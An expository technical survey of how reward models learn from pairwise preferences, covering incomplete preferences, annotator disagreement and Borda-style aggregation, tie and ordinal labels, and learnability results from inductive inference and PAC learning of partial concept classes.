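Standard utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, a single utility function represents them, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for people who cannot rank every pair. (In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as first stated and gave stronger assumptions under which it holds.)

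Later economists call a function u an "Aumann utility" if lottery p has higher expected u than lottery q whenever the person prefers p to q, and equal expected u whenever the person is indifferent between them. The converse fails because u also ranks pairs of lotteries that the person does not rank, so u alone is not enough to recover the person's preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solve this problem by using a set of utility functions. A 2002 manuscript of the same title, signed Manolo, gives the theorem as follows. Suppose that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. A reflexive and transitive preference satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

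p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the preference between them. Continuity means that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. If U contains a single function, this is standard expected utility theory. The preferences determine U up to changes such as adding constants to its functions or including positive combinations of functions already in the set.

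A set of utilities gives a comparison rule that can abstain:

- Prefer y₁ if every u in U ranks it at least as high as y₂ and some u ranks it higher.
- Call the two equal if every u gives them the same value.
- Return ⊥ if some u ranks y₁ higher and another ranks y₂ higher.

Suppose a user cares about accuracy and kindness but has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. Response A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, B scores 1 and 3, and A+ scores 3.5 and 1. The rule ranks A+ above A but returns ⊥ for A against B and for A+ against B, so it passes the small-improvement test. A weighted average of the two scores is an Aumann utility, and it never returns ⊥. With equal weights, A+ beats B by 2.25 to 2, but with a quarter of the weight on accuracy, B beats A+ by 2.5 to about 1.6. Both averages agree with all of the user's preferences.

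This ⊥ arises because the user has no ranking to report, which more data would only confirm. By contrast, a few more labels could resolve the ⊥ for two pairs of responses that no comparison connects.

Requiring unanimity can leave many comparisons unanswered. If k utilities ranked responses independently, they would all agree on a random pair with probability 2^(1−k), which is 50% for two utilities and about 6% for five. Real standards of quality overlap, so the answer rate should be higher, but adding utilities can never raise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that take intervals as values. An interval can express imprecision, but a rule that answers only when two intervals do not overlap could also return ⊥ for A+ against A, even though A+ is clearly better.

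### People who disagree

Even if every annotator has a complete ranking, the annotators as a whole may not. Suppose a third of them rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair.

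A group can also produce perfectly orderly votes that conceal how much is at stake. Suppose that in one population 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer B by 5 units. In another population the same 60% prefer A by 1 unit, but the other 40% prefer B by only 1 unit. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes in both. The average advantage of A is

- 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 in the first population, and
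- 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 in the second.

Average utility is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second, but no number of anonymous votes is enough to tell which population cast them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Low-income students then miss information about how to afford college, in exchange for a small convenience to the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any learner that uses a fixed rule to turn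 pairwise votes into one utility function will rank options wrongly by average utility for some population, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

Their theorem assumes that people vote without error. Noise reveals the size of a reward gap through error rates when all annotators share one reward function, but populations with different rewards can still produce the same vote totals. In the example above, Bradley–Terry noise changes the totals, giving A 44% of the votes in the first population and 55% in the second. But A also gets 44% if 40% of people prefer it by 5 units and 60% prefer B by 2.54, and its average advantage is then about +0.5, compared with −1.4 in the first population.

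Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. Their result (Proposition 5.1) holds for any setting with at least two responses, at least two types of user and a choice probability that varies continuously with the reward gap. Changes in the number of people on each side can offset changes in the strength of their preferences, leaving the votes the same.

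### What the fit learns instead

Training still produces a ranking. As in the example of uneven attention, it follows average win rates when annotators compare all pairs equally often, which is also how the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a model that can assign any score to any response. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

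average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z is a response drawn at random from those that annotators compare. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted reward.

The Borda score of a response depends on its competitors. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. One type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5 against 4.5 and 4, and it wins 50.2% of its comparisons with the first. But the first response wins 57% of its comparisons with the third, while the second wins only 52%. With the same users and preferences, the second response has the highest Borda score if the third makes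 up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first has the highest score if the third makes up 4%.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. They found that changing how often each answer appears in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. The survey questions have a few fixed answers, so the rates may be quite different for chatbot responses.

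Borda also tends to favour compromise. Suppose one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary can narrowly beat each of the others while having the lowest average reward. Halpern and colleagues note that a response with a high Borda score is broadly acceptable but may be bland.

Average utility may not be the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between a person's rewards for two options is the log odds that they choose one over the other, so averaging also gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more. The theorem therefore means that developers cannot describe the fitted reward as average welfare without further evidence, but it does not show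 that Borda is the wrong rule.

### Detecting disagreement and asking who voted

A model can fit aggregate preferences well and still predict poorly for every subgroup. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, illustrates this with a small simulation that fits one Bradley–Terry model to two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. When the conflict is strong, the fitted weights fall to almost zero. The mean squared error is 0.008 for the aggregate preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups, about eight times as much. In a separate sweep from low to high diversity, the ratio of the two errors grows from 1.08 to 4.32.

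The collapse happens because the two groups' preferences cancel out. If equally large groups have reward gaps z and −z, each response in a pair gets a (σ(z) + σ(−z))/2 share of the votes, which is always one half. A model that gives every response the same score then fits the combined vote share perfectly. The simulation has only two groups and no human data, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the error is in deployed reward models.

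Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context by training a model to output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. They used a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and withheld the criterion from the model. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. Wide distributions show where annotators may be applying different standards, but not which annotators apply which standard.

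Information about annotators can resolve more. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and so to correct the fit approximately. An exact solution is possible if one representative of every type labels every pair and the types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person of type u chooses y₁ are exp(Δ_u), where Δ_u is that type's reward gap. If the representatives choose independently, the odds that they all choose y₁, rather than all choosing y₂, are the product of these terms:

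exp(Δ₁) × exp(Δ₂) × … = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …).

The unanimous votes therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and so their average. For instance, if one type prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 5, their representatives agree about 27% of the time, and only 1.8% of those agreements favour A.

This method discards every comparison on which the representatives disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly, depends on the texts only through the policy's probabilities, and converges to the right answer must also discard these comparisons. In an experiment with three simulated types of user, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The gain requires many more labels, because each pair needs repeated votes until all three types agree. Averaging separate reward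 models for each type could use all the data, but would require training and storing several models.

### What labels can record

Annotators can report some of these differences if the form lets them. When annotators refused to compare two clips, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of their training data. Some of these refusals probably reflected a lack of information rather than incomparable values, since they found that longer clips of the Atari games were often easier to compare because they gave more context. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether seeing more would help the annotator decide.

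Many labelling schemes let labellers declare a tie but not decline to answer. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), for example, describes a prompt for a model to compare two videos of a robot performing a task. The prompt allows a tie only if "both videos genuinely show the same level of task completion", so that ties carry information about the ranking. This is sensible for a single criterion such as task completion. But if one robot picks up the right object and the other reaches the right place, a labeller who cannot weigh one success against the other must still pick a winner or call them equal.

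Statistical models of ties make the same assumption. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, the probability that y₁ wins is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + λ exp(r₂)),

where λ ≥ 1 controls how common ties are. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both possible wins. With λ = 2, equally good responses tie a third of the time, and the rate falls to 13% when one response has a reward 2.2 higher. A tie is thus evidence that two rewards are close. If developers record "cannot compare" as a tie, they teach the model that A equals B and that A+ equals B, and the small-improvement problem returns.

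Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, study finer labels, such as "slightly better". They note that the developers of the language model Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the other two. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and minimise

−Z ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) ln σ(r₂ − r₁).

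A tie counts as 0.5. They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers y₁.

If this assumption holds, finer labels reduce noise. If 80% of people prefer y₁, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A finer label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower Rademacher complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

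A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the labels in these experiments. For a small Llama model, accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. Adding ties without changing the number of examples improved accuracy on data like the training set, but had mixed effects on the outside benchmark. Training on ties alone failed, as expected, because a constant reward fits them perfectly. Like other experiments that use a reward model as the labeller, these could not include incomparable pairs.

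A label of 0.5 can stand for three different situations:

| What annotators think | A against B | A+ against B | If they may decline to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | Even split | Most choose A+ | They report a tie |
| They cannot rank A and B | Even split if forced | Still about even | They decline |
| Half strongly prefer each | Even split | Still about even | They choose, and disagree |

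Discarding ties removes evidence that two rewards are close, and discarding refusals can make a ranking look better supported than it is. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare A with B, and 700 decline to answer, 180 choose A and 120 choose B. Without the refusals, 60% of the answers favor A, the same share as if all 1,000 had answered and split 600 to 400. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both cases.

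### A system that must choose anyway

A chatbot has to send some response, even if its user could not rank the candidates. For a single choice, using a complete ranking is largely harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard, due to the economist Amartya Sen, on which a choice is justified if no available option is better. Choosing the response with the highest Aumann utility always meets this standard, because any better response would have a higher utility.

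The fixed ranking given by a scalar reward also prevents a series of swaps from leaving a system with something worse than it started with. Without such a ranking, a system that may choose freely between unranked options could swap A+ for B and later B for A, even though A is worse than A+. A system could also avoid this by remembering what it had already given up.

Two policies can sometimes be ranked even when their responses cannot. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines a choice between two lotteries decided by the same coin toss. The first yields A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the second yields B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two outcomes are unranked. Yet every utility that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B gives the first lottery a higher expected value, so the first lottery ranks higher under the unanimity rule. A policy is also a lottery over responses,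 so training can improve it even if A and B remain unranked.

The need to choose does not justify treating the size of an arbitrary reward gap as a measure of preference. In the accuracy and kindness example, equal weights put A+ ahead of B by 0.25. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A+ against B by exp(12.5), or about 270,000. If accuracy had a quarter of the weight, the optimal policy would almost eliminate A+. A developer might prefer to keep the reference policy's balance between unranked responses, but a single score could do this only if A, B and A+ all scored the same, and training could then no longer favour A+ over A.

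## Total and partial learners in the theory of inductive inference

Even when the comparisons determine a complete ranking of the responses, an algorithm still has to find it. Inductive inference, a branch of learning theory that grew out of a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold, studies which targets an algorithm can find from a growing stream of data. Its theorems separate two demands a developer might make: that the learner always produce a reward model, and that the reward model always produce a score.

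### Identification in the limit

In Gold's model, data arrive one item at a time. After each item the learner, which is a computer program, conjectures a program that describes the target. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program and never changes it. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner need not detect when this has happened. A learner that always outputs the same program identifies one target trivially, so the question is which classes of targets a single learner can identify.

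The data can be a text, which lists the members of a set in any order, or an informant, which labels numbers as members or non-members and eventually labels every number. A stream of comparisons can serve as an informant for a preference relation. Each ordered pair of responses is assigned a number, which is labeled 1 if the target prefers the first response to the second and 0 if it does not. If both (A, B) and (B, A) are labeled 0, the target prefers neither response, but the labels do not determine whether it ranks them equally or cannot rank them.

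*Learning from Informants* (Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel, 2018) gives an example that adapts easily to preferences. Suppose the target preference is for the longer of two responses, with finitely many exceptions. A learner can conjecture that the longer response is preferred except in the pairs where the data have shown otherwise. Once the last exception has appeared, the conjecture is correct and no longer changes, but the learner can never rule out another exception.

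Preference comparisons match an informant exactly only if annotators never err and eventually compare every pair. Real annotators make mistakes and compare only some of the pairs, so the theorems below apply to reward models only by analogy. None of the papers discussed here proves its results for reward models.

### A learner that must always answer

A partial learner may run forever on some data without producing a conjecture. Aschenbach and colleagues prove that if a partial learner M with full memory can identify a class from informants, so can a total learner M′. After n items, M′ does the following:

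1. It runs M for n steps on each initial stretch of the data (the first item, the first two items, and so on).
2. It finds the longest stretch on which M finished in that time, and outputs M's conjecture for that stretch.

Suppose M needs 5 steps on the first three items, 400 on the first four, 20 on the first five, and more than 20 on any longer initial sequence. After ten items, M′ outputs M's conjecture for the first three, and after twenty, it outputs M's conjecture for the first five.

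If M finishes on a given stretch, the time limit will eventually be long enough for M′ to obtain the result. M′ therefore follows M with a delay, and if M settles on a correct program, M′ later settles on the same one. M′ can always output an older conjecture, so it does not have to determine whether M will finish.

The method works only if old conjectures are acceptable. It can fail if every conjecture must fit all the data so far, a requirement that learning theorists call consistency, because an old conjecture may contradict the newest label. Aschenbach and colleagues prove that some class of decidable sets (sets for which a program can decide membership) has a consistent partial learner but no consistent total one.

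They also show that consistency can be a demanding requirement even with just two candidate targets, the set of all numbers and the set H of programs that halt when run on their own code. A total learner can conjecture "all numbers" until it sees a 0, which marks a number outside the target, and H from then on. This fits all data from either target. But no learner can identify both targets and also fit every other possible body of data. If one could, we could give it enough data about H that it would keep conjecturing H whatever further true data arrived, and then add the claim that some program x belongs to H. The learner would keep its conjecture if the claim were true, but would have to change it to fit the data if the claim were false. Its response would therefore reveal whether x halts on its own code, which no algorithm can decide for every x.

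Reward-model training does not impose this requirement. Annotators contradict one another, and the training loss penalises a poor fit without forbidding it.

### Learners with limited memory

Requiring a learner to be total can also reduce what it can learn when it cannot access all its past data, because the simulation has to rerun M on earlier parts of that data. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (Berger, Böther and colleagues, 2020) proves this for three kinds of learner with limited memory, all learning from positive data. A set-driven learner receives the set of items that have appeared, but not their order or frequency. An iterative learner receives only the newest item and its own previous conjecture. The third kind receives only the newest item, and the proof for this kind is the shortest.

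Let h be a partial learner of this third kind. It reads each number as the code of a program, runs that program on input 0, and conjectures the set that the output describes. If the program runs forever, h gives no conjecture. Suppose that a total learner h′ with the same memory limit could identify every set that h identifies. The recursion theorem, a standard result in computability, lets us write programs that use their own code. We can therefore write two programs, a and b, that each compute what h′ conjectures on a and on b.

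- If the two conjectures differ, both programs output a description of the set {a, b}. Then h identifies this set, but h′ keeps changing its conjecture on the data a, b, a, b, and so on.
- If the two conjectures are the same, a describes the set {a} and b describes the set {b}. Then h identifies both sets, but h′ must be wrong about at least one of them.

The argument requires h′ to be total because the programs a and b cannot continue until h′ outputs its conjectures. If h′ ran forever on a, both programs would run forever too, and h would not identify any set that contains them.

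h′ would still fail if it could answer "don't know". Programs a and b can detect that answer and respond by describing {a} and {b}, and h′ then never conjectures anything for at least one of these sets. The partial learner has an advantage because it is allowed to run forever on data that no target in the class would produce. A training program that stops and reports that it has too little data lacks this advantage.

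The learning power lost by requiring totality also depends on the kind of data. A set-driven learner with positive data cannot keep measuring time when the target is finite, because new members stop appearing. An informant keeps labelling new numbers, so the learner can measure time by the growing set of labels. Aschenbach and colleagues describe how to turn any successful learner from informants into a set-driven one by sorting the labels into numerical order. Combined with their simulation, this gives a learner that is both total and set-driven, so requiring totality loses no learning power here. Iterative learners do lose power, even with labelled data, according to *Learning Half-Spaces and Other Concept Classes in the Limit with Iterative Learners* (Khazraei, Kötzing and Seidel, 2020).

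Iterative learning can fail for a simpler reason, whether or not the learner is total. Khazraei and colleagues cite the class that contains every finite set and the set of all numbers. A learner with full memory can identify this class from labelled data, but an iterative learner cannot. After enough positive labels, the iterative learner must conjecture "all numbers" and keep that conjecture when one more positive label arrives, so it has no record of that last number. If every later label is negative, it ends up with the same conjecture as if the number had never appeared.

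Training a neural network by gradient descent resembles iterative learning, because each update depends mainly on the current weights and the latest batch of comparisons. But developers can store the comparisons and reuse them. Moreover, the sets that separate total from partial learners consist of programs whose behavior depends on the learner's conjectures, and it is hard to see why human preferences between chatbot responses would have that structure.

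Any learner can be made total under all these memory limits if we relax what counts as success. Doskoč and Kötzing (2020), in *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference*, report that requiring totality does not reduce what can be learned if the learner only has to be correct from some point on and may keep switching between equivalent programs. The total learner outputs a program that first runs the partial learner on the data and then runs the partial learner's conjecture. The total learner always answers, but if the partial learner runs forever, so does the program it outputs. A reward model's makers would not accept a predictor that can run forever.

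### Conjectures that must decide every comparison

Gold's learner may conjecture a program that only lists the members of a set. For preferences, such a program would eventually confirm every preference that the target has, but it might run forever on one that the target lacks. A reward model has to score every response, so a closer match would require every conjecture to output yes or no on every input. No algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program meets this requirement.

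A learner that must meet this requirement on all possible data can identify fewer classes. The classical proof uses functions that describe themselves, and we can adapt it to complete, transitive rankings. We group all responses into pairs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that every candidate ranking puts all responses in earlier pairs above all those in later pairs, so only the order within each pair can vary. A ranking is then a list of yeses and noes, where a yes means that the first response in the pair beats the second. We call a ranking self-describing if, for some number e, its list begins with e yeses and then a no, and program number e computes the ranking.

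A learner can identify every self-describing ranking by counting the yeses before the first no and conjecturing program e from then on. Now take any total learner whose conjectures always decide every comparison. By the recursion theorem, there is a program with some number e that computes the following ranking:

- The first e answers are yes and the next is no.
- For every later pair, the answer is the opposite of what the learner's conjecture predicts after seeing the answers for all earlier pairs.

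Program e always finishes, because the learner always gives a conjecture and the conjecture always gives an answer. The ranking is therefore self-describing. But whenever the learner has seen the answers for all earlier pairs, its conjecture is wrong about the next one, so it never settles on a correct program. (Comparisons between different pairs have known answers, so they can arrive at any time without helping the learner.)

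The learner that reads off e succeeds because its conjectures only have to work when the data come from a self-describing ranking. On other data, program e may run forever. Every self-describing ranking orders all responses, so this separation does not depend on the target being incomplete.

Berger and colleagues examine when a learner's conjectures have to decide every input. Their results are for learners with full memory and positive data, on classes of decidable sets. Each requirement in the table below lets a learner identify strictly more classes than the one above it.

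| Which conjectures must decide every input | Number of classes a learner can identify |
|---|---|
| All conjectures, on any data | Fewest |
| All conjectures, on data from a target in the class | More |
| Only the final, correct conjecture | More still |
| None, since the final conjecture may just list the members | Most |

Berger and colleagues also checked whether the loss came from requiring the learner to be total. Adding that requirement to the second row made no difference, so for learners with full memory, the loss comes from the demand on the conjectures.

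### Why fixed architectures avoid this cost

The drawback disappears if a program can list all the candidates as programs that decide every input. Learning theorists call such a class an indexable family. Gold's learner conjectures the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each check finishes because every candidate halts on every input. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the first correct one, and each eventually contradicts some label, so the learner reaches a correct candidate and keeps it.

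A small change makes this learner total. After n labels, it checks only the first n candidates. If none of them fits, it conjectures a table of the labels seen so far, with a fixed answer for every other input. The modified learner always answers, and its conjectures all fit the data and decide every input. If such a list included all the self-describing rankings, this learner would identify them, so no such list can exist.

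Networks with a fixed architecture do form such a list. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, and each setting computes a score for any text up to the maximum length in a limited number of steps. Trying every setting is infeasible in practice, but the existence of a finite list shows that computability does not make a total reward model harder to identify. If some network on the list computes the true ranking, and error-free labels eventually cover every pair, requiring the learner to score every text does not prevent it from identifying that ranking. If no network on the list computes the true ranking, the learner cannot identify it exactly, whether or not it may abstain along the way.

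In the simple case of a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, the model ranks y₁ above y₂ exactly when the weighted sum of their feature differences is positive. The differences that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Khazraei and colleagues observe that half-spaces, suitably encoded, form an indexable family, so Gold's method can learn them from labelled data. They also construct an iterative learner for half-spaces. It stores useful data in its conjecture until it has enough to determine the boundary, and after that ignores any data consistent with that boundary.

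Identification in the limit puts no bound on how many comparisons any of these learners needs. A candidate may fit the first billion labels and contradict the next one, and a developer who stops training before that label cannot tell from this theory that the candidate is wrong. Statistical learning theory does bound the error after a finite number of examples.

### "Partial learning" in a different sense

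"Partial learning" can also mean that the learner outputs one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. This sense goes back to Osherson, Stob and Weinstein in the 1980s and is unrelated to learners or predictors that decline to answer. The learner never has to settle on one program. If program 5 is correct, a learner that conjectures programs 5, 2, 5, 7, 5, 9, 5, 12 and so on, repeating only 5, succeeds even if every second conjecture is wrong.

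*Combining Models of Approximation with Partial Learning* (Gao, Stephan and Zilles, 2015) studies partial learning with learners that always output a conjecture, so they are total learners in the terminology of this reference. Partial learning is a very weak criterion. One learner can partially learn, from positive data alone, every set that a program can list, but no learner can identify all of these sets in the limit.

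Because the criterion places no limit on how bad the other conjectures are, Gao, Stephan and Zilles ask whether the learner can also approximate the target. They show that it can for computable functions by constructing a single learner that partially learns every computable function and whose conjectures, from some point on, each differ from the target on only finitely many inputs. For any particular input, all sufficiently late conjectures are also correct, but the point at which they become correct can differ from input to input. A developer who stops at some stage and deploys the latest conjecture therefore has no guarantee about the inputs that users will send.

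### Conjecturing what several candidates share

In Gold's model the data eventually cover everything, while reward models face comparisons that leave many pairs out. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, study a version with missing data. The target is an infinite set K from a known list of candidates, but the learner sees only the members of some infinite subset C, and no non-members. It cannot hope to recover K itself, because two candidates may both contain C. Instead, it succeeds if its conjecture M eventually satisfies

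C ⊆ M ⊆ K.

M must contain everything that ever appears in the data and nothing outside the target. When C is the whole of K, M must therefore equal K, as in Gold's model.

A learner that may only conjecture single candidates can fail even in simple cases. Suppose each candidate is the set of multiples of one prime number, and the data list the multiples of 6. The target could be the even numbers or the multiples of 3. If the learner conjectures the even numbers, it may wrongly include 2, and if it conjectures the multiples of 3, it may wrongly include 3.

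Kleinberg and Wei let the learner conjecture the intersection of finitely many candidates. In this example, it can take the prime factors of the first number, drop any prime that does not divide a later number, and conjecture the set of numbers divisible by all the remaining primes. If the data begin with 60, 12 and 18, the learner starts with 2, 3 and 5, drops 5 because it does not divide 12, and then conjectures the multiples of 6. This set contains all the data and lies inside the target, whether the target is the even numbers or the multiples of 3.

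If we treat a ranking as the set of ordered pairs in which the first response beats the second, intersecting rankings works like the unanimity rule for a set of utilities. In the earlier example of two unconnected pairs of responses, A > B > C > D and C > D > A > B both fit the majority choices. They share only A > B and C > D, so their intersection returns ⊥ for A against C. In terms of preferences, C ⊆ M ⊆ K describes a predictor that answers every comparison the annotators will ever make and never states a preference that the target lacks. This is an analogy too, since the theorems concern infinite sets and error-free data.

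Some collections of candidates cannot be identified even if the learner may conjecture finite intersections of them. Suppose the candidates are the set of all numbers and, for each n, the even numbers together with 1 to n. An adversary can list the members of one of the smaller sets until the learner conjectures a subset of it, which the learner must eventually do in case that set is the target. The adversary then reveals an odd number outside the set and continues with a larger candidate. If this goes on forever, the data eventually include all numbers, but the learner has infinitely often conjectured a set that is too small. Kleinberg and Wei give an exact condition for when identification is possible, based on how well finite amounts of data separate the candidates. When the condition fails, identification is impossible even if the learner may conjecture any infinite set.

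A weaker guarantee holds for every countable list of infinite candidates. There is a learner whose conjectures eventually all lie inside K, and infinitely many of those conjectures contain all of C, though the gaps between them can be arbitrarily long. A preference predictor with this guarantee would eventually make no mistakes when it answers, but it might spend long periods declining comparisons that annotators have not yet made and that a less cautious predictor would get right.

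## Learning comparisons that are undefined for some pairs

Statistical learning theory bounds the number of comparisons a learner needs if a small error rate is acceptable. In its standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, examples arrive at random from an unknown distribution, and a target function labels each one 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of functions that contains the target. It PAC-learns the class if, for every ε and δ above zero, it can use some finite number of examples to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. The same number must suffice for every target in the class and every distribution.

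Whether such a learner exists depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible combination of labels on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules that accept responses up to some maximum length has VC dimension 1. Some of these rules accept a 200-word response and others reject it, but none accepts a 300-word response and rejects a 200-word one. The class of all functions on an infinite set has infinite VC dimension, and the labels of some points give no information about the labels of the others.

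A class of ordinary functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picking any function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Reward-model training is similar but uses a smoother measure of error.

### Targets with gaps

In the standard model, every function labels every point. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* credits Long with extending the model to functions that are undefined on some points. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) developed the theory in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*. They write ⋆ where a function is undefined, and call a set of such functions a partial concept class. The ⋆ is part of the target function, unlike ⊥, which a predictor outputs when it declines to answer.

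*Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting a person's political opinions from past votes. On some issues the person has no firm view, and past votes may not help predict the next vote. The task can become feasible if either prediction is accepted on those issues.

Alon and colleagues assume that every training and test example falls where the target is defined. They count a prediction of ⋆ as an error, so the learner gains nothing by abstaining and may as well output a total predictor.

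The usual definition of VC dimension also applies to partial classes. A partial class shatters a set of points only if its functions give those points every combination of zeros and ones, and a star counts as neither. Replacing zeros or ones with stars therefore can't increase the VC dimension.

Leaving comparisons undefined when two rewards are close can greatly reduce the VC dimension. With N features, the comparisons that linear rewards (weighted sums of features) produce have VC dimension N, as *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) notes for half-spaces through the origin. If the weights and the feature differences are vectors of length at most 1, and a comparison is undefined when the reward gap is smaller than τ, the VC dimension is of order 1/τ², however many features there are. With τ = 0.1, it is of order 100 even if the network supplies 20 million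 features.

We can see where 1/τ² comes from by taking pairs of responses that each differ in just one feature, a different one for each pair. The learner needs a weight of τ on that feature to make the first response win by τ, and a weight of −τ to make it lose by τ. Each weight adds τ² to the squared length of the weight vector, which can be at most 1, so the class can order up to 1/τ² such pairs in every possible way. The Perceptron algorithm (1958) gives the matching upper bound, because it makes at most about 1/τ² mistakes on data with this margin.

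Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class, like a class of ordinary functions, is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This remains true when no function in the class fits the data perfectly and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best fit. When some function does fit perfectly, the learner needs at most on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, where d is the VC dimension.

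A comparison may also need more than two labels. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the theorem to any fixed number of labels, replacing the VC dimension with the related Natarajan dimension. A target could then label two equally good responses as a tie and be undefined only for responses that people cannot rank.

### Why the usual recipe fails

When functions can be undefined on some points, empirical risk minimization (ERM) can fail even on a learnable class. Suppose there are 1,000 points, and each function in the class gives the label 0 to exactly 500 of them and is undefined on the rest. No function gives the label 1, so the VC dimension is 0. A learner that always predicts 0 is never wrong and needs no data.

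An ERM learner has to choose a function from the class, so it has to guess where the target is defined. Suppose it has seen 100 different points where the target is 0. It must choose 400 of the remaining 900 points for its other zeros. If every possible target is equally likely, each of the 400 unseen points in the target's domain has a 44% chance of being chosen. The learner therefore leaves about 222 of them undefined, an error rate of 44% over the target's 500 points. It fails because it tries to reproduce where the target is undefined, which is unnecessary.

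An obvious remedy is to fill in the gaps first and run ERM on the resulting class of total functions, a completion of the partial class. (Alon and colleagues call it a disambiguation.) In this example, filling every gap with 0 leaves a single function. In general, the choice of values matters. Take two points and four functions:

| Partial function | Careless completion | Careful completion |
|---|---|---|
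| 0⋆ | 01 | 00 |
| 1⋆ | 10 | 10 |
| ⋆0 | 00 | 00 |
| ⋆1 | 11 | 01 |

None of the partial functions is defined on both points, so the class cannot shatter the pair and has VC dimension 1. The careless completion contains all four labelings of the pair, so it has VC dimension 2, while the careful completion leaves out the labeling 11 and keeps VC dimension 1.

Alon and colleagues prove that there is a partial class with VC dimension 1 whose completions all have infinite VC dimension. However the undefined values are filled in, the resulting total functions together shatter arbitrarily large sets. They also show that no total class can be chosen so that every ERM algorithm over it learns this partial class.

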